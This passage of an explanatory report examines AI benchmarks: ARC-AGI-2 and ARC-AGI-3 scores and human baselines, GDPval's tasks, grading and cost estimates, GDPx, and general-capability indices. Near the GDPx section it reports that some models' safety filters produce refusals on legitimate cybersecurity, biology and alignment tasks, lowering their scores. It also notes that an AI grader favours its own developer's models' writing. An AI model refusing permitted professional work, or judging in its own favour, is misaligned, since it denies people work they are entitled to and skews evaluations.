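*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it. Chollet's definition of intelligence depends on how much practice a system has had, which ARC-AGI-2 scores don't record. Two models could both score 60%, one after training on a million similar puzzles and the other after training on none. ARC Prize publishes the cost per puzzle as a measure of efficiency, but this covers only running the model, not training it.

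### Public and private puzzles

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2*, the benchmark's official page, lists 1,000 public training puzzles and three evaluation sets of 120 puzzles each. Anyone can download the public evaluation set. ARC Prize tests commercial models on the semi-private set, so it has to send those puzzles to the companies' servers, where they could leak. Scores on the private set decide the annual contest on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions. Contest entries run offline, so the puzzles never leave Kaggle's machines. ARC Prize matched the three evaluation sets so that people's average accuracy on them differs by no more than one percentage point.

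This arrangement is partly a response to weaknesses in ARC-AGI-1, the original version. Four competitions used the same 100 private puzzles, and contestants received roughly 10,000 scores on them, each of which could reveal a little about the hidden puzzles. In the 2020 contest, entries together solved 49% of the private set, mostly by brute-force search through combinations of simple operations. ARC Prize removed puzzles solved by this method from the new evaluation sets.

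### What the human figures mean

Between November 2024 and May 2025, 407 people tried candidate ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in 90-minute sessions. They received $115–150 for taking part, plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. Several "human scores" come from this study.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 100% | Puzzles that at least two people solved, in full or in part |
| 62% | Successful attempts at all 1,848 test grids in the study, including those ARC Prize later rejected |
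| 66% | Successful attempts at test grids, apparently without the rejected puzzles |
| 75% | Successful attempts, grouped by puzzle |
| 60% | The average on ARC Prize's website, for an unclear set of puzzles |
| 53% or lower | An outside estimate for the semi-private set |

The 100% figure describes what the group could do and does not mean that anyone solved all 120 puzzles in a set. However, ARC Prize's leaderboard shows it beside the scores of individual models. The LessWrong post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* calls this comparison misleading and offers the 53% estimate instead. According to a chart from the study, an average of about 4.8 people solved each semi-private puzzle, and ARC Prize had said that about nine or ten people tried each one.

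That estimate may be too low. The study recorded 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test grids, or about 7.3 per grid. If the semi-private puzzles had the same number of attempts, 4.8 successes would be a success rate of 66%. A typical participant therefore probably solved between half and two-thirds of the puzzles they tried. They might have done better with more time per puzzle, because the fixed session and the $5 reward made it sensible to skip hard ones.

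Chollet and colleagues found no clear relationship between participants' results and their occupation, programming skill or mathematical background. This suggests that specialist knowledge gives little advantage on the puzzles. The researchers also take it as a sign that the puzzles measure general problem-solving, but showing that would require comparing participants' scores with a separate measure of that ability.

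### Scores and costs since 2025

ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025. Two months later, Chollet and colleagues listed no system with a score above 3%, and they treat scores below 5% as noise. ARC Prize (2025) reported far higher scores that December, and the best systems have since passed 85%.

| Date | System | Set | Score | Cost per puzzle | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | OpenAI o3 (medium effort) | Semi-private | 3.0% | not given | Chollet and colleagues |
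| November 2025 | NVARC, Kaggle winner | Private | 24.0% | $0.20 | ARC Prize |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Semi-private | 31% | $0.81 | ARC Prize |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Semi-private | 37.6% | $2.20 | ARC Prize |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro in Poetiq's harness | Semi-private | 54% | $31 | ARC Prize |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 (highest effort) | Semi-private | 52.9% | $1.90 | LessWrong post |
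| Early 2026 | Gemini Deep Think | Semi-private | 85% | not given | LessWrong post |
| December 2026 | Yi-Chia Chen, Kaggle winner | Private | 91.25% | not given | Faisal |

Gemini Deep Think's 85% is above every estimate of the average person's score. The cost of a given score also fell quickly. GPT-5.2 nearly matched Poetiq's result for about a sixteenth of the price.

Companies build commercial models such as Claude and Gemini for many purposes and run them in their own data centres. A Kaggle entry only has to solve ARC puzzles, and it has twelve hours on four modest graphics processors to solve 240 of them, or three minutes per puzzle. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* gives the contest's computing budget as $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each.

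In 2025 the leading Kaggle entries were small, specialised systems. NVARC used a model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), trained it on artificial puzzles, and then trained it further on each test puzzle's examples before it answered. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes a much smaller system, the Tiny Recursive Model, which scored 8% on ARC-AGI-2 with 7 million parameters.

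By 2026 the distinction had become less clear. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry built on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a general language model with 176 billion parameters that Frieder compressed to fit the contest's hardware. The entry scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard, which uses the semi-private set. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices in design and training rather than any single one.

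### Refinement loops

Many of the best systems use a *refinement loop*, in which they propose a solution, check it and revise it. ARC puzzles suit this method because every puzzle comes with solved examples. A model can write a program that applies a possible rule, run it on the example inputs and compare the results with the correct outputs. If they differ, the model can use the errors to revise the program. A program that gets every example right may still fail on the new grid, because more than one rule can fit a few examples.

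Developers have built such loops in several ways. Jeremy Berman's system writes and improves candidate rules in plain English, while Eric Pang's writes them in Python and saves useful pieces of code for later puzzles. According to the reference list of *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026), Berman's system scored 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and Pang's scored 26.0%. In Frieder's system, several agents write and test programs separately, and another component inspects their work and revises the answers. Poetiq's loop raised Gemini 3 Pro's score by 23 points but made each puzzle about 38 times as expensive.

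Reasoning models do something similar within a single answer when they check and reconsider a guess. Gemini 3 Pro solved one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle with 96 reasoning tokens and Gemini 3 Deep Think solved it with 138,000, so a longer search is not always necessary.

Chollet and colleagues argue that current AI can reliably automate a kind of task if the model knows enough about the field and there is a way to check its answers. ARC-AGI-2 always provides a way to check, but much professional work does not, so a refinement loop's gains on these puzzles may not carry over to tasks like writing a legal opinion.

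### What models already know about ARC

A model can learn what ARC puzzles are generally like without ever seeing the private ones. In their January 2026 report, Chollet and colleagues argue that this is happening with both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, and they call it knowledge overfitting. Because the public and private puzzles closely resemble each other, a model trained on enough public material may have much less to work out for itself.

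ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the next version of the test, describes how a developer could do this deliberately. A model invents new puzzles and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning behind the correct ones. Repeating the process could produce millions of puzzles, enough that little in the private set would be unfamiliar. Matching the sets makes scores comparable but also makes this preparation more effective.

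The evidence that models know the format comes from a test of Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC Prize gave the model grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or any colours, but in its reasoning the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours that ARC assigns to those numbers. It had almost certainly seen ARC material in training, which is unsurprising because ARC Prize publishes the training puzzles for developers to use. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported a score of 75.7% for an early version of o3 that OpenAI had trained on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1.

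Knowing the colour code does not by itself help a model find a rule. Chollet and colleagues believe that familiarity with ARC raises scores, but can't say by how much or whether developers intended it. In 2025, familiarity with the format was not enough to do well on ARC-AGI-2. The ARChitects, a system built for the 2024 contest, scored 56% on ARC-AGI-1 but 2.5% on ARC-AGI-2, though the two tests look the same.

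### From puzzles to games

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. It gets no instructions, so it has to work out what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. ARC Prize published 25 games and kept 110 hidden. It made the hidden games harder than the public ones and unlike them, so that practising on the public games would help less.

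Each level is scored by comparing the number of actions the model takes with the number a typical successful person takes. If the person finishes in *h* actions and the model in *a*, the model scores (*h*/*a*)², with a cap on the credit for beating the human figure. A model that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more. A model could score 50% overall by finishing every level with about 41% more actions than the human baseline, so a score of 50% doesn't mean that it won half the games.

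At launch, the four leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 also scored below 1%. Claude Opus 5 then reached 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize found that by September, GPT-6 Astra was using fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

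Faisal reports that in the results of 4 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led in ARC Prize's standard harness with 81.2%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra with 70.3% and Gemini 4 Argon with 49.8%. In harnesses that preserve the model's reasoning between moves, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% and Gemini 4 Argon 97.5%. The best Kaggle entry, from Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%.

Scores on the public games warrant more caution because developers can tailor a harness to games they have seen. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports 85.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol in NVIDIA's harness, compared with 13.3% in ARC Prize's own test on the same 25 games. ARC Prize doesn't accept public-game scores on its official leaderboard because of this risk. To demonstrate it, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% by replaying human moves.

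Researchers also disagree about what makes the games hard. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that performance depends more on perception than on planning. ARC Prize says that perception is not the limiting factor. It cites a game on which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% alone and 97.1% with a specialised harness, although the model received the grids in the same form both times. On another game, it scored 0% with and without the harness. The first result shows that the model could make sense of the grids in at least one game, but perception may still be the limiting factor in others.

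### A general gain, or a trained skill?

The high scores may mean that AI models have become better at reasoning in general. Results on ARC-AGI-1 support this reading. Language models grew more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, with little effect on the best scores. Scores then rose sharply as reasoning models and training on each puzzle's examples came into use. Reasoning models also made large gains in olympiad mathematics and competitive programming in 2025. A skill specific to coloured grids would not explain those gains, although developers may have trained for each of these fields separately.

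The other reading is that developers have learned to train for this kind of puzzle. Several systems with no broad abilities do fairly well on ARC-AGI-2. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger present AlexNot, a program with no neural network that solved 13.33% of the public evaluation set for $0.000035 per puzzle. They also adapted its method to recover equations from noisy data, so the approach has some use outside ARC. In 2026 a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard. A score of 35% is therefore possible without anything like the general abilities of a commercial model. It is less clear whether a small specialised system could reach 85%, since Frieder's entry relied on a large general model.

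The release of ARC-AGI-3 roughly tested the two readings. Gemini Deep Think had scored 85% on ARC-AGI-2 in early 2026, but in March the related Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.4% on the new games. If high puzzle scores had reflected an ability to cope with any new problem, the drop should have been smaller. Part of the drop came from the scoring rule, which gives almost nothing for slow solutions, and from a harness that let models keep little of their earlier reasoning. Scores later rose to nearly 100%, but that rise is also hard to interpret because outsiders don't know whether developers trained their models on similar games.

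Both readings are probably partly right. A high ARC-AGI-2 score from a general model is good evidence that it can infer a rule from a few examples when it knows the format and can check its guesses, but much weaker evidence that it will cope with an unfamiliar kind of problem. A developer could measure how much of the score comes from training for the test by training two otherwise identical models, one with ARC-like puzzles and one without, and comparing them on ARC and on unrelated tasks.

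No direct evidence appears to link ARC scores to practical work. ARC Prize's paper on ARC-AGI-3 argues that progress on ARC-AGI-2 tracked the reasoning abilities that made coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex commercially successful. The timing fits, but the argument isn't based on comparing models' ARC scores with the quality of their work for users. EconoTimes (2026) notes that OpenAI highlighted GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 but reported no result for the model on GDPval, a test of professional work.

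## What does GDPval measure?

OpenAI released GDPval in September 2025 to test models on work that people do for a living. Each task begins with a brief like one a manager or client might send, and experts compare the model's work with a human professional's. The name refers to gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces. OpenAI used GDP to choose which industries to include.

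### How OpenAI chose the work

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) chose the occupations in *GDPval* from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. From each sector they took the occupations with the highest total wages, usually five, and kept only those that were mainly digital. An occupation qualified if GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, classified at least 60% of its tasks as digital, with tasks weighted by measures such as importance and frequency. Workers in the 44 remaining occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total. The occupations include software developers, lawyers and nurses, as well as concierges, police supervisors and private detectives.

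Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all, based on their own work. OpenAI accepted fewer than one applicant in ten. Each task went through about five human reviews. OpenAI published the briefs and reference files for 220 of the tasks, five per occupation, and the paper's scores come from this public set.

OpenAI puts the average task at seven hours of expert work, but a few very long tasks raise that average. Half of the full set takes four hours or less by the experts' estimates, while the longest task takes 605 hours.

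### One task, from brief to grade

Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* reproduces one public task, for audio and video technicians. A touring band needs a stage plot, a one-page diagram that shows each venue where to put the microphones, amplifiers and monitors (the speakers that let performers hear themselves). The brief lists what each of the five members needs. Both lead singers wear in-ear monitors but also want a speaker in front of them, and the drummer sings and needs a speaker at about ten o'clock. The bass player also plays accordion and acoustic guitar, each of which needs its own connection box. The model must return a landscape PDF with icons, labels and numbered lists of inputs and outputs, and number the floor speakers counterclockwise from stage right.

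That brief contains nearly everything needed for the task, but about two-thirds of GDPval tasks also come with reference files. Brand and Burnham (2026) summarise one such task in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* An account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to send a prospective client a quote. The model gets the client's request and a spreadsheet of prices, looks up the relevant World Health Organization standards online, and produces an Excel file.

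A grader who works in the same occupation reads the brief and any reference files, then ranks two or more unlabelled deliverables. For the stage plot, the grader can check the numbering and the position of the drummer's speaker, but also has to decide whether a stage crew could use the page. The model's deliverable gets a win, a tie or a loss against the human expert's. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

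### Win rates and ties

A model's *win rate* is the share of comparisons in which graders prefer its work to the human expert's. Some published figures also count ties, which can raise the number substantially. In February 2026, Brand and Burnham reported that GPT-5.2 Pro had won 60% of its comparisons and tied 14%, while GPT-5.2 had won 50% and tied 21%. Pro led by ten points on wins alone, but by three (74% to 71%) with ties included. Brand and Burnham prefer to include ties because some human deliverables leave little room for improvement. A client who wants expert-quality work would also be satisfied with a tie.

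At launch, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with experts. The rise to 74% in under five months suggests rapid progress, but these figures measure how often a model's work matched or beat one expert's attempt at a well-defined task, not how much of the expert's job the model could do.

Mercor, a company that supplies data to AI developers, has scored newer models on the public tasks and on an extended set of its own. Grok 4.6 scored 86.0% on the public tasks and 61.8% on Mercor's, while Claude Fable 5 scored 78.6% and 65.3%. Fable 5 had the lowest score of the five leading models on the public tasks but the highest on the extended set. Harder tasks would explain why every score fell, but the change in order suggests that public scores may partly reflect how familiar each model is with this kind of task. Mercor has a commercial interest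 in showing that the public tasks are no longer enough.

### How far graders agree

Expert comparison makes it possible to grade work that has no single correct answer, but experts often disagree. Patwardhan and colleagues score a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and define the agreement between two graders as one minus the difference between their scores. Average agreement was 71%.

That agreement rate is less impressive than it sounds, because two graders tossing coins would agree 50% of the time. Chance agreement is higher for weak models. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of its comparisons, and two graders who each picked it at random at that rate would agree 78% of the time (0.125² + 0.875², ignoring ties). The paper found more agreement on weaker models and attributed this to their work being easier to tell from a human's, but higher chance agreement may explain some of it.

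OpenAI dealt with the disagreement by collecting many judgements. Each model attempted every task three times, and three experts graded each attempt, which makes nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. That many comparisons mostly cancels out random differences of opinion, but not tastes that graders share. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance, such as the layout of slides, while GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy and lost mainly because of its formatting. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares. A longer prompt telling the model to inspect its files before submitting them removed the squares and raised its win rate by 5 percentage points. A client would value that improvement too, though perhaps less than correct figures. Brand and Burnham note that OpenAI hasn't explained what it did to make graders judge as paying customers would, rather than by superficial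 features.

The comparisons were also less blind than OpenAI intended, because an experienced grader could sometimes guess which deliverable came from a model by its style. Claude often wrote in the first person, OpenAI's models often used long dashes, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

Because expert grading is slow and expensive, OpenAI built an automated grader from GPT-5. It agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. If chance agreement is 50%, the grader's agreement above chance was about a quarter lower than the experts'. The grader agreed less with experts on OpenAI's own stronger models, which fits other evidence that models favour their own writing. It cannot grade 12 of the 220 public tasks, for reasons such as its lack of internet access. OpenAI offers it as an experimental service and still recommends human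 experts.

### GDPval-AA and its Elo ratings

Many of the GDPval figures published in 2026 come from GDPval-AA, a separate test run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. It uses the same 220 public tasks but has no human graders or human deliverables. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, each model works in the firm's own harness, with web search and a Linux computer, for up to 250 turns. One of three AI judges, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, then compares two models' anonymous submissions for the same task. Using judges from three companies limits the influence of any one company's model.

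Artificial Analysis turns the results into *Elo ratings*, a system best known from chess. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected win rate against B is 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)), with a tie counting as half a win. In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866 and Gemini 4 Carbon had 1733. With that 133-point gap, Opus's expected win rate against Gemini is 1 / (1 + 10^(−133/400)), or about 68%. The firm's method also allows for unreliable judges, so the actual share of judgements in Opus's favour may be somewhat closer to half.

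Small gaps between ratings mean little. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was rated 10 points below Opus 5.5, which gives Opus an expected win rate of 51%. Each rating had a margin of error of about 26 points.

Artificial Analysis fixes the scale by setting one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600, so only the differences between ratings are meaningful. A rating of 1866 doesn't show whether a professional would accept the work. Ratings from different versions aren't comparable. systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2* describes a new baseline in June 2026, and Artificial Analysis (2026) anchored the scale again in September.

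No OpenAI model was among the top fifteen in late November. This may be partly because of how long the models work on each task. Artificial Analysis (2026) counted 24 turns per task for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 60 for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. A model that stops early has less chance to check its files, and OpenAI's experiment with GPT-5 showed that such checks raise win rates.

### "100x faster and 100x cheaper"

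OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), the launch announcement for GDPval, reported that the best models could complete its tasks roughly 100 times faster and 100 times more cheaply than experts. OpenAI added that these figures include only the model's running time and fees, not the time people spend checking the work, asking for changes and putting the result to use.

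Patwardhan and colleagues calculated how much time GPT-5 saves when an expert has to check its work. On average, a public task took a human expert 404 minutes and cost $361 in wages. GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes and cost 76 cents, which made it 90 times faster and 474 times cheaper. Checking its work took an expert 109 minutes and cost $86. The researchers assumed that the expert keeps the model's work if it would win against a human's, and otherwise does the task from scratch. GPT-5's win rate was 39.0%, so the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which is 44 minutes less than the expert would take alone.

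| Model | Win rate | Speed gain without checking | Speed gain with checking | Cost gain without checking | Cost gain with checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 5,172× | 0.90× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1,265× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 480× | 1.13× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 474× | 1.18× |

GPT-4o made the expert slower because checking its work took more time than its few successes saved. If the expert instead keeps asking GPT-5 for new attempts until one is good enough, the speedup rises to 1.39 times, and the cost falls by a factor of 1.63.

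Checking time limits how much a better model can speed up the work. If running and checking times stayed the same, a model with a 74% success rate, which GPT-5.2 Pro reached counting ties as successes, would make the work 1.8 times faster. A model that always succeeded would make it 3.6 times faster, because the expert would still spend 109 minutes on each check. Larger gains require faster checking, or enough trust in the model to skip some of it.

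The paper's estimates could be too low. Its graders had to read an unfamiliar brief and compare several deliverables. An expert who had set the task could probably check the result faster, and might correct a flawed draft instead of replacing it. If the expert still caught every failure, the gain from GPT-5 may have been well above 1.12 times, but a gain of 90 times would require using its work unchecked.

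### What the tasks leave out

OpenAI gives the model the information it needs, which employees often have to find for themselves. Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much this matters by cutting the briefs to 42% of their original length on average, removing details such as where to find data in the reference files. GPT-5's win rate fell, and the model struggled in particular to work out the missing context. GDPval also leaves out the irrelevant files, company policies and confidential data found in real offices, as well as tasks that depend on specialised company software or unwritten knowledge.

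The model can't ask questions or respond to comments. For example, the stage-plot brief puts the drum kit "center down stage", which normally means near the audience, but drummers usually sit at the back. A technician would ask the band before sending the plan to every venue. The model has to choose an interpretation, and the grader has to decide whether it chose well.

Some GDPval tasks represent weeks of work, but the model receives one brief and submits one set of files, and no client changes the plan halfway through. Even so, models' win rates were highest on tasks that take people less than two hours and declined steadily as tasks got longer. In February 2026, the top score on the Remote Labor Index, which uses freelance projects averaging 29 hours, was 4%, while GPT-5.2 Pro's score on GDPval was 74%. AA-Briefcase, a newer test from Artificial Analysis, uses projects that last several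 weeks and involve thousands of files. But the model starts each task afresh, sometimes with standard versions of the earlier work, so its early mistakes don't accumulate as an employee's would.

More than half of the tasks involve research, usually on the live web, so outdated tasks are a growing problem. Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of the public tasks assume a date that has since passed. One is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a model tested in 2026 can look up what happened.

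Win rates also don't show how bad the losing deliverables are. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate a sample of the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to a human's. The experts rated nearly half acceptable but weaker than the human's work, and preferred the model's work in 23% of cases. They rated the other 29% bad or catastrophic. About 3% of the sample was catastrophic, a category for errors such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. If the sample is typical and GPT-5 loses 61% of its comparisons, about 18% of all its deliverables are unfit for use, including just under 2% that are catastrophic.

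GPT-5's work was therefore usable much more often than its 39% win rate suggests, but its rare catastrophic errors could cost more than the model saves. At a cost gain of 1.18 times, the saving is about $55 per task. If each catastrophic deliverable cost $3,000 and the expert checking the work missed them all, one in every 55 would cancel that saving. A single error in medicine or law can cost far more than $3,000. The paper states that its cost estimates leave out such mistakes.

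### How much of the world of work it covers

GDPval's main advantage over other tests of AI agents is its breadth. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) compared 43 benchmarks with O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. They used GPT-5 to match each benchmark task to the job families and work activities it involves. People who checked 90 sampled tasks agreed with the matches about 90% of the time. GDPval covered 47.8% of job families, tied with one other benchmark for the highest share. It also covered 58.5% of what the study calls skills, more than any other benchmark.

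Those percentages correspond to 11 of 23 job families and 24 of 41 work activities. A category counts as covered if even one task matches it, so the percentages are not shares of all the work people do. OpenAI's own count for the public set is similar for activities, 26 of 41, but the set includes only 208 of O*NET's 1,470 more specific tasks, or 14%. Broad coverage also doesn't show whether office work requires a different ability from exam questions.

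Most other benchmarks are much more lopsided than GDPval. Wang and colleagues found that they concentrate on computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. They estimated that management work is 88% digital, yet it makes up only 1.4% of benchmark tasks. Legal work makes up 0.3%. GDPval includes lawyers and several kinds of manager, but it excludes physical work and most work that consists of dealing with other people. When Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2026) presented *GDPval* at a machine-learning conference, their abstract described its contents more narrowly than before, as "knowledge-work tasks".

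Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) think a benchmark should not aim for broad coverage or choose tasks by share of GDP, because they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a limited number of sectors where the best models bring high returns. They write for SemiAnalysis, which publishes a paid newsletter, and introduced a rival benchmark called *GDPx* in November 2026. It covers eleven fields, including chip design, cybersecurity, quantitative trading and AI research itself, and deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance. They also argue that GDPval's tasks are outdated because OpenAI designed them before AI agents were in common use.

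The best model scores 12% on GDPx, which leaves far more room for improvement than GDPval does. Almost every model scores zero on the finance and legal tasks, so those tasks can't yet distinguish most models from one another. Safety filters lower the scores of models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, so a low score in those fields may reflect refusals rather than a lack of skill.

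Kan and colleagues present their forecast of where revenue will come from as a belief, and they support their ranking mainly by noting that it matches their own impressions of the models. They also built GDPx with 14 specialised data suppliers, which stand to gain if AI developers decide they need harder and more specialised tasks. Even if the forecast is right, the fields where AI companies earn most may not be the ones where AI helps the most workers. An investor may learn more from GDPx, but GDPval at least samples the work of compliance officers and customer service staff.

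## Do these tests measure one ability or several?

Models that write good reports and spreadsheets also tend to do well on graduate science questions and mathematics. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks using rank correlations, which equal 1 when two tests put the models in the same order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 for all pairs of tests, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. A model's rank in coding is therefore a fair guide to its rank in mathematics.

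Part of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. A model from 2025 beats one from 2019 on almost any test, so in a sample that includes both, test scores will correlate strongly whatever the tests measure. The tests may agree less on models released within a few months of each other, which are the ones buyers usually choose among.

The *general factor* is the single statistical dimension that accounts for most of the shared variation in models' scores. To find it, a statistician makes a table with a row for each model and a column for each test, then finds the weighted sum of the columns that best captures how the rows differ. If the tests measured unrelated abilities, no single sum would capture much. In Greg Burnham's analysis for Epoch AI, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the best sum captured about half of all the variation. Every test had a positive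 weight, even ones as different as GPQA Diamond (0.30) and SWE-bench Verified (0.23).

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) turns this pattern into a scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give each model *m* a capability C_m and each benchmark *b* a difficulty D_b. They predict the model's score from the gap between the two:

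score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. The slope α_b determines how fast the score rises with capability. The curve is almost flat far below or far above the test's difficulty, so the test hardly separates models in those ranges.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two tests with the same estimated difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 is 4.6 points above that difficulty, so its predicted score is σ(0.08 × 4.6), or 59%, on WeirdML and σ(0.21 × 4.6), or 72%, on ARC-AGI. A model with an ECI of 140 has a predicted score of 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML but only 13 on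 ARC-AGI, so ARC-AGI separates similar models better but saturates sooner.

A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the observed scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations of model and benchmark. Models scored on both an old, easy test and a new, hard one link the two tests, so the method can place two models on one scale even if they have no test in common. The index used 41 benchmarks in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

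Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number cannot fully describe a model, and say they chose it for simplicity. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula still accounted for an average of 81% of the variation. But it was fitted to those same scores, so it would probably predict results on a new test less accurately.

### A scale with no natural unit

Epoch AI sets the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It calls the absolute values meaningless but treats the steps as equal, so a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that the equal steps come from the choice of curve, not from the data.

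Algebra supports the objection. If K = e^C for each model and L = e^D for each benchmark, the formula becomes K^α / (K^α + L^α), which predicts the same score as the original formula for every model on every test. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year on Ho and colleagues' original scale, which looks like linear growth, but they gained 73% a year on the K scale, which is exponential growth. Benchmark scores can't show which scale is right, because both scales predict the same scores.

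The order of the models is much more reliable. Lewis found that ECI values correlate at about 0.97 with the models' plain ranks, so changing the curve would not change the broad picture. Claims about the speed of progress depend more on the curve. Ho and colleagues estimated that progress among leading models sped up from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year around April 2024. Lewis thinks this acceleration could be an artefact, because the formula assumes the same shape of curve for every test, while people keep designing new tests to separate the newest models.

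To make the index more concrete, Epoch AI publishes curves that show the expected score on each benchmark at any ECI. When it launched the index, it also noted that a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the *time horizon* measured by METR, a group that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long people need for the tasks that it completes half the time. Hours are easier to understand than ECI points, but the time horizon is also a test result, so it doesn't connect the index to anything outside the tests.

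### Do tests of paid work stand apart?

A separate GDPval column on a leaderboard is most useful if GDPval measures something a general index misses. Zhu examined whether it does, using a copy of Artificial Analysis' leaderboard from 6 July 2026. The data covered twelve benchmarks and 421 configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting. Zhu classed four benchmarks as economic: the AI-judged version of GDPval, Terminal-Bench v2.1, and two tests in which the model serves a simulated customer, τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking. The other eight included tests of scientific knowledge, scientific coding, long documents and following instructions. The main results use only the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve.

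Every pair of tests had a positive correlation, and the average was 0.79. When Zhu summarised the scores with three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the common variance (the variation that the tests share). Release date explained about half of the variation between models on this factor (R² = 0.505), so the factor at least partly reflects newer models scoring higher on all the tests. After Zhu removed the trend over time from every score, the first factor's share fell to 59.6%, though with so few configurations the true fall could be anything from zero to more than 30 percentage points.

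The economic tests did not form a factor of their own. Zhu decided in advance to keep a factor only if it was larger than random numbers would usually produce in a table of the same size. The first factor measured 9.53 against a threshold of 1.79, and the second measured 0.91 against 1.57, so only the first passed. Only one factor passed after the adjustment for release date as well. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the four economic tests grouped together on one of them. But AA-Omniscience, which tests factual knowledge, and a test of hard coding tasks were both more closely tied to that factor than either of the customer-service tests, so it is hard to call it a factor for paid work.

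Zhu then predicted each test's scores from the other eleven tests and checked the predictions on configurations not used to fit them. For the economic tests, a plain average of the other scores explained 77.1% of the variation, while three factors explained 80.8%. The improvement is small but unlikely to be due to chance (the mean squared error fell by 0.037, with a 95% interval from 0.019 to 0.055).

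Both findings can be true because Zhu's rule counts a second factor only if it is large enough to stand out from noise, which is hard with 96 configurations, while extra factors can improve a prediction by consistently removing a little error. Similarly, a pupil's average mark predicts their physics mark well, but knowing that they are better at mathematics than at languages helps a little, even if physics isn't a separate talent. The three factors also improved predictions for the eight other tests, by slightly more on average, so the benefit isn't specific to paid work.

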